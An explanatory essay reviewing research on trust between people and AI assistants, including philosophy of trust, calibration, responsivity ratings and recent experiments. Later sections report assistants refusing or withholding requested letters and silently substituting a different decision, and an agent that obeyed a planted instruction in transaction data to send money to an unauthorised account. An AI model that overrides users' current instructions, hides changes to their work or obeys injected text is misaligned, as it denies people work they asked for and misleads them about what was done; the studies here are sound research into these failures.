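Some philosophers think the human-human view starts from a mistake. They distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them, where relying means predicting what someone or something will do from its past behaviour. Suppose a woman gets up on Tuesdays when the bin lorry wakes her at six. If the lorry comes late one week, she may miss her train, but the driver hasn't let her down. A friend who promised to ring her at six and forgot has let her down, because she was counting on his goodwill or his promise, not just his habits.

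Philosophers disagree about what trust involves beyond predicting what someone will do. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of account. On affective accounts, a person who trusts believes the other party has goodwill or the right motives towards her. On normative accounts, she believes the other party has made a commitment and will do what they ought to do. An AI system seems to have neither motives nor commitments. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Mark Ryan therefore concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Something must be capable of being trusted before it can be worthy of trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes a similar point about accountability. Trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed by them, so talk of trusting an AI tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

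If this is right, an assistant's apology is empty, and no machine can be benevolent. The objection is also practical, because a hospital that asks patients to trust its diagnostic software may leave them unsure which people should answer for the software's errors.

Some of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. On Lee and See's definition, a user can trust software without believing it has motives. But a definition doesn't settle what she is entitled to expect. When the assistant chooses the hotel that pays commission, she may feel that the assistant has let her down, but the objection implies that only the company could have done so.

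Manzini and colleagues accept that trust based on a machine's supposed inner motives may be a category error. They still defend the word "trust", partly because people experience some relationships with AI as trust even when they know they aren't dealing with a full moral agent. That experience is a good reason to study those relationships and the harm they can do, but it doesn't make the trust appropriate. They also argue that AI systems are often too opaque and autonomous to show the regularity that mere reliance requires, and that uncertainty is part of trust. But uncertainty alone isn't enough for trust. The farmer in Mayer and colleagues' example faces uncertain rain but does not trust the weather.

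A better reply, which Manzini and colleagues take from other scholars, is that a user can trust a system in a derived sense by trusting the people who built or checked it. Those people do have motives, and they can make commitments and be held responsible for breaking them. This reply is close to the position of *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, but it still gives the user a reason to ask about more than the assistant's record.

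Another reply is that trustworthiness doesn't require goodwill, though goodwill can add to it. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who see trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On this account, a user can expect an assistant to book her trips properly without thinking that it cares about her. Yet if its designers intended it to favour hotels that pay commission, steering her towards them is also one of its functions, and so an obligation. The account needs to rule out that obligation or explain why an obligation to the user outweighs it.

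### Trusting the assistant and trusting its developer

Manzini and colleagues' own account avoids this difficulty by asking about the developer separately. A user may trust the assistant, its developer or both. Of each she can ask whether it is competent and whether it is aligned with her values and interests. Alignment here covers both integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense. For a booking assistant, the questions look like this:

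| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can it find and book a suitable room? | Does it choose the room that suits her? |
| Developer | Can it build an assistant that books reliably? | Does it have the skill, the motives and the commitments to build one that serves her interests? |

Users can misjudge what an assistant is able to do and whose interests it serves. Marketing may lead them to expect too much of an assistant, and people who tried an old version may underestimate a new one. A friendly manner can make an assistant seem to share its user's interests. Someone who asks for medical advice, for example, may assume the assistant is committed to her health as a doctor would be.

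An assistant can also be misaligned with its user, either by accident or because its developer intended it. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant trained on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health, so its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe. They also describe a travel assistant built to favour airlines and hotels that pay to reach its users. Research on making AI systems do what their developers intend could help with the medical assistant, but it would make the travel assistant better at steering users towards those companies.

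Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when a user has good reason, given her evidence, to think the other party trustworthy. This differs from calibration, which depends on how trustworthy the other party really is. If a developer hides its commissions well, a careful user may be justified in trusting the developer's assistant and still trust it too much.

### Three levels of evidence

The account therefore depends on what evidence users can get. Manzini and colleagues want this evidence to come from the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party governance.

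At the design level, developers test an assistant for accidents and misaligned behaviour, study how people use it, and monitor it after release. They can build in pauses for the user to review and authorise its actions, or block some actions entirely. In 2024, Manzini and colleagues found that most evaluations measured a system's capabilities and left out harms that arise when people interact with it. Better tests would help, but developers can't foresee every request. Assistants will also have to deal with other people's assistants, for example when two users want the same concert tickets.

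Organisational practices include internal review, testing by teams independent of those who build the assistant, and protection of users' personal data. Developers can also publish what Manzini and colleagues call verifiable claims, which are precise enough that evidence could disprove them. An example is "Payments from hotels do not affect our assistant's choices", as opposed to "We put our users first". Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking as reminders that a company's word isn't enough.

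Third parties such as regulators, auditors and professional bodies can check that a company's monitoring is honest, hold it accountable, and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues think such governance is necessary because developers have commercial aims that may conflict with users' interests, and may also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. But it can be hard to decide who is responsible, because one company may supply the underlying model and another the assistant built on it, and neither fully controls what the user receives.

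Evidence of this kind reduces the need for trust, and some philosophers call the result confidence. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's character may still be confident in him because of his certificates and the professional rules that govern his work. Some uncertainty will remain with an autonomous assistant, so Manzini and colleagues treat the evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

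Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment testing whether users who had this evidence would trust more accurately. They wrote it while working at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Google develops assistants. The argument calls for outside scrutiny of developers, so it doesn't particularly favour them, but it leaves open how much evaluation is enough.

### A competent assistant with a commission

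The assistant that prefers the £145 hotel is a good test of these accounts. It is reliable if we count only booking errors, so someone taking the human-automation view would find nothing wrong unless they also checked the hotels it passed over. Relationship equity would be even more misleading, because each smooth booking adds goodwill and the user, who never hears about the £120 room, sees no violation that would reduce it. After a year she may have dropped the rule that made the assistant ask before spending more than £200.

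Manzini and colleagues' account correctly implies that the user has good reason to trust the assistant to complete a booking but not to choose the hotel. The assistant and its developer are competent, but neither is aligned with her on that choice.

She would find this much harder to discover. A single booking proves little, since the more expensive room might have been quieter. But the developer or an auditor could give the assistant the same 1,000 requests twice, once with commissions and once without. If it chose partner hotels 300 times without commissions and 550 times with them, the commissions would account for about 250 of the 550. The user can't run this test because she can't switch the commissions off. The developer could run it without publishing the result, and an auditor may not get access unless a regulator requires it. In this case, at least, Manzini and colleagues seem right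 that testing the assistant isn't enough by itself.

Now suppose the company tells users that it favours partner hotels. The assistant is no better aligned than before, but the user can calibrate her trust. She might let it choose a room for one night near an airport, and ask to see every option for a two-week holiday. This only works if she understands the notice and remembers it while the assistant is chatting pleasantly about a hotel. Reeves and Nass found that people struggle to keep overriding their social responses, so she may not always manage this.

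A commission is also an unusually clear conflict of interest. A developer that charges a subscription has more reason to please its users, but pleasing them doesn't always serve their interests. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests and values an assistant should follow when its user wants something that would harm her or somebody else.

Financial advisers may earn more from some products than from others. A client can seldom tell from an adviser's manner whether he is putting her first, so she also depends on licensing, disclosure rules and a way to complain. Mayer and colleagues argue that outside controls like these let people cooperate without much trust. An assistant with commercial interests of its own resembles a paid adviser more than a friend, and its users need the same kind of protection.

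## The relational view: trust as something worked out during an interaction

A user asks her assistant to arrange a weekend in Edinburgh for her cousin's wedding, as cheaply as possible. It buys her a non-refundable train ticket for £45 and starts comparing hotels. Then she types "Dad's coming too". Her father uses a wheelchair, so she now needs seats beside a wheelchair space and a hotel with a lift. The assistant has made no mistakes so far, and it may well be acting in her interests. The outcome now depends on whether it works out how much her message changes the plan and, if it doesn't, on whether she notices.

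The relational view is meant for situations like this one. Its smallest unit of study is the user and the assistant together, because a clear user and a capable assistant can still misunderstand each other. Unlike the human-human view, it doesn't require treating the assistant as a person. A rider and a horse also have to respond to each other, and the rider doesn't need to think of the horse as a person. The view doesn't need a new definition of trust either. The chapter on AI teammates in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites relational work but starts from Lee and See's definition.

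The main statement of the view is *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2021). John Lee, who also co-wrote the 2004 review, did much to establish calibration as the aim of design, but here he argues for a different aim. Chiou and Lee point out that automation has become more capable while organisations have become less hierarchical, which turns operators from supervisors into partners in the work. They conclude that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than aim to maximise trust or even to calibrate it. Designers can support this process by making automation responsive.

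### Situation, semiotics, sequence and strategy

The framework has four parts, and the Edinburgh trip can illustrate each of them.

The decision situation is what each party is trying to achieve and how the result depends on what both of them do. Suppose a fully refundable train ticket would have cost £60. If *p* is the chance that the user will have to cancel, the refundable ticket costs her £60 × (1 − *p*) on average, and the non-refundable one costs £45 whatever happens, so the refundable ticket is the better buy when *p* is above one in four. The assistant had the fares, but only the user knew that her father had been hinting for weeks that he might come. Neither could have chosen well without the other's information, and a supervisor checking the assistant's work would have found no errors.

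Semiotics is the study of signs and what people take them to mean. It is relevant here because a user's trust in an assistant responds to what she thinks its messages mean. Suppose she is planning a trip and writes "Dad's coming too", which could be a request to add a passenger or a reason to plan the trip again. If the assistant replies "Done!" next to a hotel booking, she may think it has checked that the hotel has a lift, when it has only reserved a second bed.

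The same action can affect trust differently depending on when it happens. Asking about wheelchair access before booking a hotel will probably raise a user's trust in the assistant, but if it asks afterwards, the user may wonder what else it forgot. Earlier exchanges also change how the user interprets later ones. After ten jobs in which the assistant spoke up about every problem, the user will take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

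A strategy is a way of making choices over a series of exchanges, and each party's strategy affects the other's. The assistant might ask for approval before every purchase, or only before purchases it can't reverse. If it asks too often, the user may start approving everything without reading it, and then asking no longer protects anyone. A designer would miss this effect if they tested the strategy only on people using the assistant for the first time.

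Lee and See had already described a loop in which trust affects what a person sees of a machine, which in turn affects later trust. In their relational framework, Chiou and Lee want researchers to study how people change automation as well as how automation changes people. They suggest that responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may now matter more to design than reliability and reliance.

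### Depending on each other

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who work on robots and software agents, reach a similar position by asking what people and machines need from each other in joint work. Some of these dependencies are required, as when the assistant needs the user's card to pay for the train. Others are optional but improve the result, as when the user mentions that the lift at one hotel was out of order last summer.

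A designer who simply divides the work into the user's tasks and the assistant's tasks will provide for the card but forget the lift. To prevent this, Johnson and Bradshaw propose making each party observable, predictable and directable to the other. The user should be able to see that the assistant is about to book, anticipate what it will choose, and redirect it before it pays. These needs remain when the assistant is more autonomous, because the user has more to catch up on after it has worked alone for an hour than when it stops after each step.

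Chiou and Jessica Lee make a related criticism of lists of what humans do better and what machines do better. Such lists suited early 20th-century production lines, where planners could settle the tasks in advance, but they are less useful when people have to abandon a plan halfway through.

They also contrast the relational view with an informational one, which treats the person as a processor of limited capacity and makes it the designer's job to give her the right information at the right time. They don't dispute that she needs the information, but more of it won't always help, since people with too many options can tire of deciding and hand over both the work and the feeling of responsibility for it. A user who is sent the access statements of 40 Edinburgh hotels, for example, might well ask the assistant to choose for her.

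### Does calibration need a right answer?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply calibration to many problems it doesn't fit. In their example, a hiker comes to a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes the path, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool deserved the trust she gave it on the question it answered, but that doesn't settle whether she made a good decision.

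Benk and Sokol's argument relies on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible states of the world and the consequences of each choice, even if they still have to find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem they can't, because some of what matters is unknown and perhaps unknowable. They think calibration makes sense only in small worlds. Judging whether trust matches trustworthiness requires somebody who can tell which of the system's outputs are correct. There is a correct answer to how long a path is, but nobody at the fork could have said which path wouldn't end in an injury.

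Calibration also requires that the standard of correctness not change. People often form their preferences while they are deciding, and an assistant can influence them. If it persuades a user that a hotel's closeness to the station matters more than a low price, it has changed the standard by which she will judge its choice. Finally, calibration takes the problem as given, so she only has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. Benk and Sokol say that many experiments meet these conditions by quietly replacing a large-world problem with a small-world version.

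One reply is that calibration only needs a sharper definition, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, who compare people's reliance with that of an ideally rational decision-maker. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework assumes known values for every outcome and rational updating of beliefs, so it works only once someone has defined the problem. They add that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies this kind of decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it under deep uncertainty.

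Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help at several levels. At the lowest level, it helps a person choose between the paths. At the next, it helps her decide how to choose. She could wait for the fog to clear, phone a more experienced hiker, or delegate the choice to the tool, so trusting its recommendation is one strategy among several. At the highest level, it helps her work out her goals and alternatives.

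Their answer refutes the idea that a single formula can define good reliance everywhere, but it is a weaker objection to calibration as Lee and See described it. A hiker whose trust had functional specificity would have trusted the tool about distance but not about safety. Large problems also contain smaller questions that have right answers. Nobody may be able to say which Edinburgh hotel is best for a family that hasn't decided how long to stay, but whether a hotel has a lift is a matter of fact, and the user is better off knowing how often the assistant gets such facts wrong.

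Calibrating trust in an answer does not reveal questions that nobody asked. Neither the hiker nor the tool mentioned shelter, and well-judged trust in an answer about distance would not have prompted either of them to. Responsivity is supposed to help with this, but it has a similar problem, because it is hard to say which responses were useful if nobody can say what a good outcome would be. Benk and Sokol propose judging the process by how well it represented the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

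### Trying to measure responsivity

Chiou and Jessica Lee accept that the relational view has been too abstract to test. Evidence should be able to count against a useful concept, but it couldn't count against "trust is relational". They therefore concentrate on responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within specific goal environments. Because this is a quality of a machine, people can in principle rate it. They propose five working criteria for responsivity.

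| Criterion | What the machine should do | On the Edinburgh trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the information, time, tools and privacy protections it needs, and give timely warning when it lacks them | Warns that it can't confirm wheelchair spaces on one of the trains |
| Human-centredness | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when she has missed something | Points out that the ticket she already has is in the wrong carriage |
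| Collaboration | Make clear who is doing what, and take as much initiative as the situation calls for | Shortlists hotels and asks her to ring them about the bathrooms |
| Contextualisation | Follow changes in the surroundings, in the person's feedback and in its own capabilities | Treats her message as a change to the whole trip |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own | Keeps to the budget she agreed with her father when a suite tempts her |

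The last criterion reflects the US Department of Defense's support for the work, since the example of a shared goal is a commander's. When a soldier and a machine serve under the same commander, the commander can settle what their shared goals are. Nobody has that role when a person uses an assistant to book a family trip, and the assistant's provider might willingly decide the goals itself. An assistant that steered her to partner hotels could then score well if the rater counted the provider's sales as a shared goal.

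The criteria began as 15 problems that the project's specialists knew could arise when people work with machines. The team sorted these problems into five groups. To check the resulting criteria, it searched the research literature, found 2,981 relevant titles and selected 315 for full review. Chiou and Jessica Lee report substantial support for all five criteria and no evidence of gaps, although support for some details, such as the importance of feedback, was much easier to find than for others. This suggests that the criteria cover qualities other researchers also consider important. The review can't show that two people would give the same machine the same score, or that a machine with a high score leads to better decisions. The team still had to write the rating scale and test it on participants.

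Some of that work has since appeared in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version with six criteria. Communication is now a separate criterion, and alignment with shared goals replaces prioritisation. Their rating tool, MATRIX, breaks the criteria into specific behaviours, such as detecting that a person has missed something relevant. For each behaviour, a rater judges how much it would help, how often it happens and how well the machine does it.

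In a survey, responsivity scores were significantly higher when a machine did a task it was suited to than when it did one it wasn't. This is the result a sensible measure of responsivity should give, but a measure of competence would give it too. To show that responsivity is more than competence, researchers would need to compare two machines that are equally good at a task but respond differently to the person working with them.

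Lee and colleagues designed an experiment that comes closer to this. It calls for 110 people to search hundreds of news documents for signs of a terrorist threat, with help from a language model that is either high or low in responsivity. In the pilot, people rated the more responsive version higher, and their ratings of it varied less. Some also seem to have copied and pasted the model's answers. The raters therefore noticed the difference in responsivity, but the pilot data don't show whether it improved their trust or performance, which the full study is meant to test. ARLIS, the US intelligence and security laboratory that funds the continuing work, still describes validation of the tool as a hope.

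### A responsive robot

Heron and Lau (2026) tested the effect on trust directly in a small study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*. Participants tried to solve a mystery with Misty, a small talking robot that worked without a hidden human operator. In one task, they had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions, and Misty was their only source of information. In the other, they had ten minutes to find a missing robot using technical logs. Misty didn't have the answer but could suggest ways to reason about the problem.

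For some participants, the robot Misty only answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. For others, a responsive version offered help when they seemed stuck, acknowledged their frustration and talked about solving the problem together. The responsive version averaged 67 and 77 out of 100 on two trust questionnaires, compared with 39 and 59 for the other version. But the two groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 66% and 60%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

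These averages come from 24 people. Heron and Lau excluded five more because the robot had failed to understand their speech in over 60% of exchanges. With those five included, the estimated gain on the first questionnaire fell from about 15 points to about 7, with plausible values from slightly below zero to 17. A weaker effect is to be expected, since a robot can't adapt to someone whose speech it can't understand. But the robot's behaviour might affect how often communication fails, in which case excluding those sessions would exaggerate the benefit. Some participants also took the slots of people who hadn't turned up, so assignment to groups wasn't strictly random.

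The two versions of the robot differed in many ways. The responsive one offered encouragement in 36% of exchanges, while the other offered none, but it also gave helpful guidance more often (84% against 68%). On the task that depended on the robot, 9 of 14 people with the responsive version found the culprit, compared with 3 of 10 with the other. That difference is large but statistically uncertain because the groups were so small. The extra trust may therefore have been partly a fair response to better help and partly a response to encouragement. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare people's trust with the quality of the help, which is a test of calibration. The relational view can reject calibration as the purpose of design, but it still needs calibration to check whether the trust that responsivity produces is warranted.

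### Do assistants trust their users?

If the pair is the unit of study, the assistant's trust in the user matters too. Lee and See thought that trust in machines was one-sided because a machine forms no opinion of its operator. Language models now regularly have to decide whether to act on what a user tells them, and two studies from 2026 examine how they decide.

Suppose a user says she has backed up her files and asks how to wipe her laptop. An assistant could give her only the instructions, or it could add a quick way to check the backup. Both replies help her, but only the first relies on her word. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, treat this difference as one of trust. They use Mayer and colleagues' definition, with the assistant as the party that makes itself vulnerable. They produced 2,000 conversations in which the user's ability, benevolence or integrity was in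 question, each with a trusting and a distrusting reply.

From these pairs they learned a pattern of numbers that they could add to or subtract from a model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. In all six models they tested, adding the pattern made replies more trusting and subtracting it made them less so. They also tried this on an agent that was totalling a user's spending for March. Somebody had planted a message among the transactions telling the agent to send money to an unauthorised account. The agent ignored the message and reported the total when trust was turned down, but sent the money when trust was turned up.

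Lasnier and colleagues do not claim that the models experience trust. In the agent tests, they also applied the pattern to everything the agent read, including bank records and other tool output, so it may work more like general credulity than like an opinion about one person. The result does show that developers can adjust how readily an assistant takes people at their word, and that either extreme causes problems. An agent that believes too little, for example, may refuse or double-check legitimate requests.

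*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests seven language models in 324 scenarios. In each, the model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or help. Chu and Huang specified every probability and loss, so they could calculate the sensible choice with the smallest loss at each step. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5%.

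Most of the models tested too often. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of these scenarios, a team could pay 0.30 units to test a junior colleague's contribution. The result would have reduced later losses by only about 0.05, but six of the seven models bought the test anyway. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have improved the later decisions.

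Models could also adjust to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to a performance-based contract after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. A user in that partner's position would find that good work made the assistant less cautious, but never enough for it to stop paying for protection against her.

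The partners in these scenarios were simulated, and real users' error rates aren't known in advance. Chu and Huang's method is also calibration of the small-world kind that Benk and Sokol describe. Still, both studies indicate that assistants now make decisions about relying on people and can make them badly. Trust is mutual in this limited sense, although the assistant still has nothing of its own to lose.

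### When history binds the user

A responsive assistant learns what its user is like. MATRIX includes an item for adapting to a person's tendencies over time, and machines that adapt more score higher. But people change their minds, and an assistant that has learned a user's habits may keep acting on them after the user wants something different.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request without permission. This is roughly the reverse of sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user currently says. Yang collected public accounts of similar behaviour. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and described it as the last. The assistant listed the day's previous "final" attempts, told the user that this was procrastination,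 and refused. In another, an assistant declined a programmer's request for a complete piece of code, but the programmer had authorised the refusal by telling it at the outset not to write complete code, and was delighted.

Forum posts can't show how common the problem is or what causes it, so Yang tested six models in a controlled setting. Each model held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive about whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter that contradicted the position they had reached, usually an offer to take Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could retest wrote the letter every time, so that conversation caused the resistance.

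Even when the models wrote the letter, they didn't always follow the instruction, and 71 of the 197 letters contained changes nobody had asked for, often an added apology. In a further test, a founder talked through a stock market flotation, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email to tell the board. Only 9 of the 90 replies were emails announcing that decision. Another 36 announced a delay or pause instead, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email.

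Yang then studied what people do with such a letter. In an online experiment, 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant, whose replies were scripted, on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. After a major backer pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it wrote what they had asked for, 88.3% of participants sent the letter. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the difference, 86.7% sent a letter, but three quarters of the group sent the suspension and only 11.7% sent a cancellation.

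Some of the people who sent the suspension letter may have been content with it. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so the answers can't show whether people had noticed the change, or whether they adopted the assistant's decision after acting on it. Among those whose assistant complied, 43.3% also ended up preferring suspension, which suggests that many were never firmly decided. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, only approve it, hold it or ask for changes. These limits make the figure of three quarters a poor guide to everyday use, but they don't account for the 11 people who sent a suspension letter when they wanted to cancel.

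Participants rated the assistant that switched the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that obeyed. They found assistants that objected openly much pushier, yet every letter they sent after an open objection was the one they had asked for. On a questionnaire about how smoothly an interaction went, the assistant that overruled its user would therefore score better than the ones that objected openly. This is a serious problem for any measure of responsivity that depends on users' impressions. MATRIX would need an item on whether the finished work does what the user last asked for, and somebody would have to check the work itself to answer it.

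The assistant planning the Edinburgh trip could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its user has taken the cheapest room on 40 earlier trips and now asks for a more expensive hotel with a lift. The assistant might treat the request as a mistake and book a cheap ground-floor room elsewhere. Yang recommends that an assistant follow a permissible current instruction over an older profile, and that it tell the user about any important departure from her instructions separately from the document or booking that contains it.

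The assistant could also ask whether she really means to spend more, but asking has a drawback too. In one version of Yang's experiment, the assistant first asked whether participants wanted to hear its opinion or go straight ahead, and only 60.7% of them went on to send the letter. The question is probably worth the interruption before she buys another non-refundable ticket, but probably not before she books a hotel room she can cancel.

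## Do people trust machines as they trust people?

Suppose a user can ask either a travel agent or an AI assistant to plan her trips, and each gets 95 of every 100 bookings right. If she judged them only on their records, she would trust them equally. The three views differ on whether she would in practice, both before she has seen either at work and after one of them makes a mistake, such as booking a flight from the wrong airport.

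| View | Trust at first | After a mistake | Handing over work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-automation | Rests on what the machine is for, and on an expectation that machines don't err | Falls further than trust in a person would, because the mistake breaks that expectation | Depends on her trust compared with her self-confidence |
| Human-human | Rests on the cues people use with each other, such as reputation and manner | Depends on what the mistake suggests about the other party's motives, and on whether they make amends | Depends also on obligations, and on what she thinks the other party makes of her |
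| Relational | Varies with the situation, so neither has a general advantage | Depends on how the two of them find the mistake and put it right | Depends on how well she can follow and redirect the work |

Researchers can test the first two views against each other by keeping an adviser's behaviour the same and changing only whether people think it is a person or a machine. This is a poor test of the relational view, according to which the label should matter less than how the person and the adviser work together.

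### One controller, two descriptions

*The dynamics of trust*, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, reports two experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant like the one Muir and Moray had used. They could control the pump themselves or delegate it. Some knew that they were delegating to an automatic controller. Others thought they were delegating to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump, so it worked equally well whoever they thought was in charge of it.

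According to Lee and See, trust developed similarly in the two groups and dropped quickly in both when the pump began to perform badly. In the first experiment, operators in both groups also delegated more when they trusted more.

However, this link was weaker when they believed their partner was human. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator's trust in both an automatic controller and a colleague she believes is human falls from 80 to 40 on a 100-point scale. She might then cut the time she delegates to the controller from 80% to 40%, but the time she delegates to the colleague only from 75% to 55%.

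In the second experiment, operators who thought their human partner would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump. How trustworthy they thought they seemed had no such effect on whether they delegated to the automatic controller. Lewandowsky and his co-authors concluded that people who work together would benefit from judging more accurately how others see them. Lee and See's graph of trust against capability leaves out this kind of calibration.

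One possible explanation for these differences is that operators feel solely responsible for the plant when working with automation, but feel they share responsibility when working with a colleague. An operator who alone will be blamed for a shutdown has good reason to take the pump back as soon as she doubts the controller. She has less reason to do so when a colleague is running it, because he would share the blame.

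But there are other explanations. Taking a job back from a colleague can seem rude, so an operator may put up with some bad pumping to avoid offending him. An operator who fears that her partner thinks poorly of her may also hand over the pump because she doubts her own skill. Either would produce a difference between the groups even if all the operators felt equally responsible.

A user of an AI assistant may resemble either group. If the assistant buys her the wrong non-refundable ticket, she usually pays for it, just as a plant operator is responsible for the plant. But an assistant that discusses the trip with her and says "we" may feel like a colleague who shares the blame. She might then leave it in charge for longer than her trust in it justifies. Reminding her that the money is hers could then help more than telling her how often the assistant is wrong.

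### Preferring one aid and using the other

People's opinions of an aid can also be a poor guide to whether they will use it. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments that compared how far nearly 275 students relied on automated aids and on other people in a visual detection task. The students said they preferred automated aids, but they rejected good help more often when it came from a machine than when it came from a person.

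According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people favour the machine in words but disuse it in practice because they expect machines not to err, an expectation that favours the machine only until its first mistake. The human-human view has more difficulty explaining this mismatch. If people treated the machine as just another colleague, there would be no obvious reason for their words and practice to differ.

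Circumstances can affect trust in human and automated aids differently. Pearson et al. (2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice about a route from a human aid and an automated one. People trusted the automation less when their workload was higher, and trusted the human aid more when they thought the risk was greater. Yet Pearson et al. also cite an earlier study in which people relied on automation more when their workload was higher. If both results hold generally, busy people may rely more on a machine while trusting it less, and a survey of their trust would then be a misleading guide to their behavior.

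### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known findings about algorithms seem to contradict each other. Both predate the spread of today's AI assistants and concern algorithms that produced a single kind of estimate.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose whether to base their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, often themselves. In some experiments the forecasts were about how well business school applicants would do, and in others about how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out. They were less likely to choose the model than participants who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

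This cost them money because the human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business school experiments and 90% to 97% more in the airline experiments. People who saw human forecasters make mistakes turned away from them less.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. They all received the same advice, but half thought it came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

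*weight of advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*

The weight participants gave the advice ranges from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely). It averaged 0.45 when the advice was said to come from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was said to come from other people. The advice was that the man in question weighed 163 pounds. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 would move to about 156 on the algorithm's advice and about 154 on other people's. The man actually weighed 164 pounds, so this person would have done better to adopt the advice in full from either source, which shows that people who "appreciate" an algorithm can still under-rely on it.

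The findings are compatible because participants had different information and different alternatives. Logg and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the algorithm's mistakes, while the aversion appeared in people who had seen the model make some. Participants in the photograph experiment also compared an algorithm with strangers, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues often asked theirs to compare it with themselves. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

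Someone can therefore, without contradiction, prefer an algorithm to a stranger, prefer her own judgement to the algorithm's, and lose interest in the algorithm once it errs. This fits the plant experiments, in which operators weighed trust in the machine against confidence in themselves. It also supports the human-automation view's prediction about mistakes, though less strongly than it first appears. People may forgive human forecasting errors partly because the errors are their own. When Lewandowsky and his co-authors compared a machine with a supposed colleague, trust in both fell quickly.

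The order of events is less tidy with assistants. Many people first hear of an assistant's mistakes from the news or from friends, then see it do several jobs well before it fails at one. They can also ask it why it made a mistake, which Dietvorst and colleagues' participants couldn't do with a statistical model. We can't predict with much confidence from either pattern what a regular user will do after an assistant makes a bad booking.

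### Choosing a guide

Whether people choose a machine or a person also depends on what they want advice about. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia to choose among five guides in 30 situations: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. The students chose an adult 35% of the time, AI 28% and a peer 25%. In a group of nine situations, mainly factual questions such as how to find out when the light bulb was invented, they chose AI 74% of the time. For social and moral questions, such as what to do about wanting revenge, they mostly chose people.

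The students had earlier rated how much they trusted each guide in general. Peers scored higher on average than AI (3.58 against 3.16), although the students later chose AI slightly more often. These results may be consistent, since a student can trust her friends more overall and still ask a chatbot about light bulbs. Her choices would then show functional specificity, which a single rating of trust can't show.

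The students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose that distrust of people redirects reliance to AI, which may seem more neutral or competent. They call this "deferred trust". If they are right, part of people's trust in an assistant depends little on the assistant itself. A user might turn to it for medical advice because a doctor once dismissed her symptoms, and she could trust it far too much even if it did nothing to encourage her.

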